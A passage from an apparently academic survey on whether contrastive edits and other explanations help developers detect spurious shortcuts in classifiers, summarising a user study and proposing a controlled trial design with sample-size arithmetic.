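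A verified contrastive edit has one advantage over these written explanations because it shows an answer that the predictor actually gave. But readers can still generalise too far from it, and none of these experiments tested whether edits create the same false confidence.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Developers often don't know what fault they are looking for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using image classifiers and explanations other than contrastive edits. They planted shortcuts in the training images, such as a text tag or a pattern of stripes that appeared only with one class.

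In the user experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, assessed a dog-breed classifier. They rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some had been warned about possible shortcuts. Each person saw predictions alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: highlighted parts of the image, the training images that most influenced the answer, or scores for how strongly the classifier relied on named concepts. The table shows the median ratings for classifiers that relied on a shortcut.

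| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Highlights | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Named concepts | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people less enthusiastic about a faulty classifier, but people who had not been warned never clearly rejected it. Among those who had been warned, only the concept scores led to rejection. Concept scores work best when users already suspect the shortcut, because they have to name the concept to test. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations reveal unknown shortcuts and argues that some may.

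These results don't transfer directly to contrastive edits, because an edit can insert a shortcut that is missing from the input, as MiCE did with the phrase planted in RACE. But that experiment had no human participants. Developers might not recognise such a phrase as a fault, since in Adebayo and colleagues' study even people who had been warned often failed to reject a faulty model.

### The missing trial

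A search for controlled studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that gave developers contrastive edits to text and measured how often or how quickly they repaired a model. Researchers have run comparable trials of other debugging aids:

- *Beyond the Traceback* (2026) had 103 people fix faulty Python code with one of three styles of error message. It reports repair rates and the time to the first correct repair separately from people's opinions of the messages.
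- *Show Me Why It's Correct* (2025) compared three ways of working on ordinary software bugs. Participants had 20 minutes per bug, and seven people worked on each combination of bug and tool.
- *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) measured whether 21 people chose correct repairs for faults in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The participants reported their own times, which are less reliable than recorded ones.

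A trial of contrastive edits could follow the same pattern. Each developer would receive a text classifier, its training data and one wrong answer to investigate. In some cases, the researchers would plant the fault and so know its cause, and in others the fault would arise naturally. In a few cases, the classifier would be sound and the gold label wrong, to test whether a convincing edit leads people to try to fix a classifier that works.

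The researchers would randomly assign developers to three groups, all of which could run the classifier on any text they liked. The first group would get no further help, the second would also see ten randomly chosen edits with the classifier's answers, and the third would see ten verified contrastive edits. Comparing the second and third groups would help the researchers tell whether any benefit came from the contrastive edits or just from having more examples to look at.

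Assessors would judge whether each developer had found the cause, without knowing which group the developer belonged to. A repair would count only if it corrected unseen cases with the same fault and kept accuracy on a general regression set within a limit chosen in advance. Repair time would be measured up to the first repair that met both conditions, and would include the time taken to generate the edits.

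Comparing average times for successful repairs alone would be misleading. Suppose developers without edits repair five easy faults in 10 minutes each, while developers with edits repair those five just as fast and also repair three hard ones in 25 minutes each. The average is 10 minutes without edits and (5 × 10 + 3 × 25) / 8 ≈ 16 minutes with them, so the more successful group looks slower. The researchers should compare the share of faults repaired by each point in time, counting unfinished cases as not yet repaired.

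The trial would also need more people than most of these studies had. Suppose 40% of developers succeed within the time limit without contrastive edits and 60% with them. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94 developers,

or 282 in three groups. Giving each developer several faults would reduce that number, though not in proportion, because a skilled developer is likely to do well on all of them.
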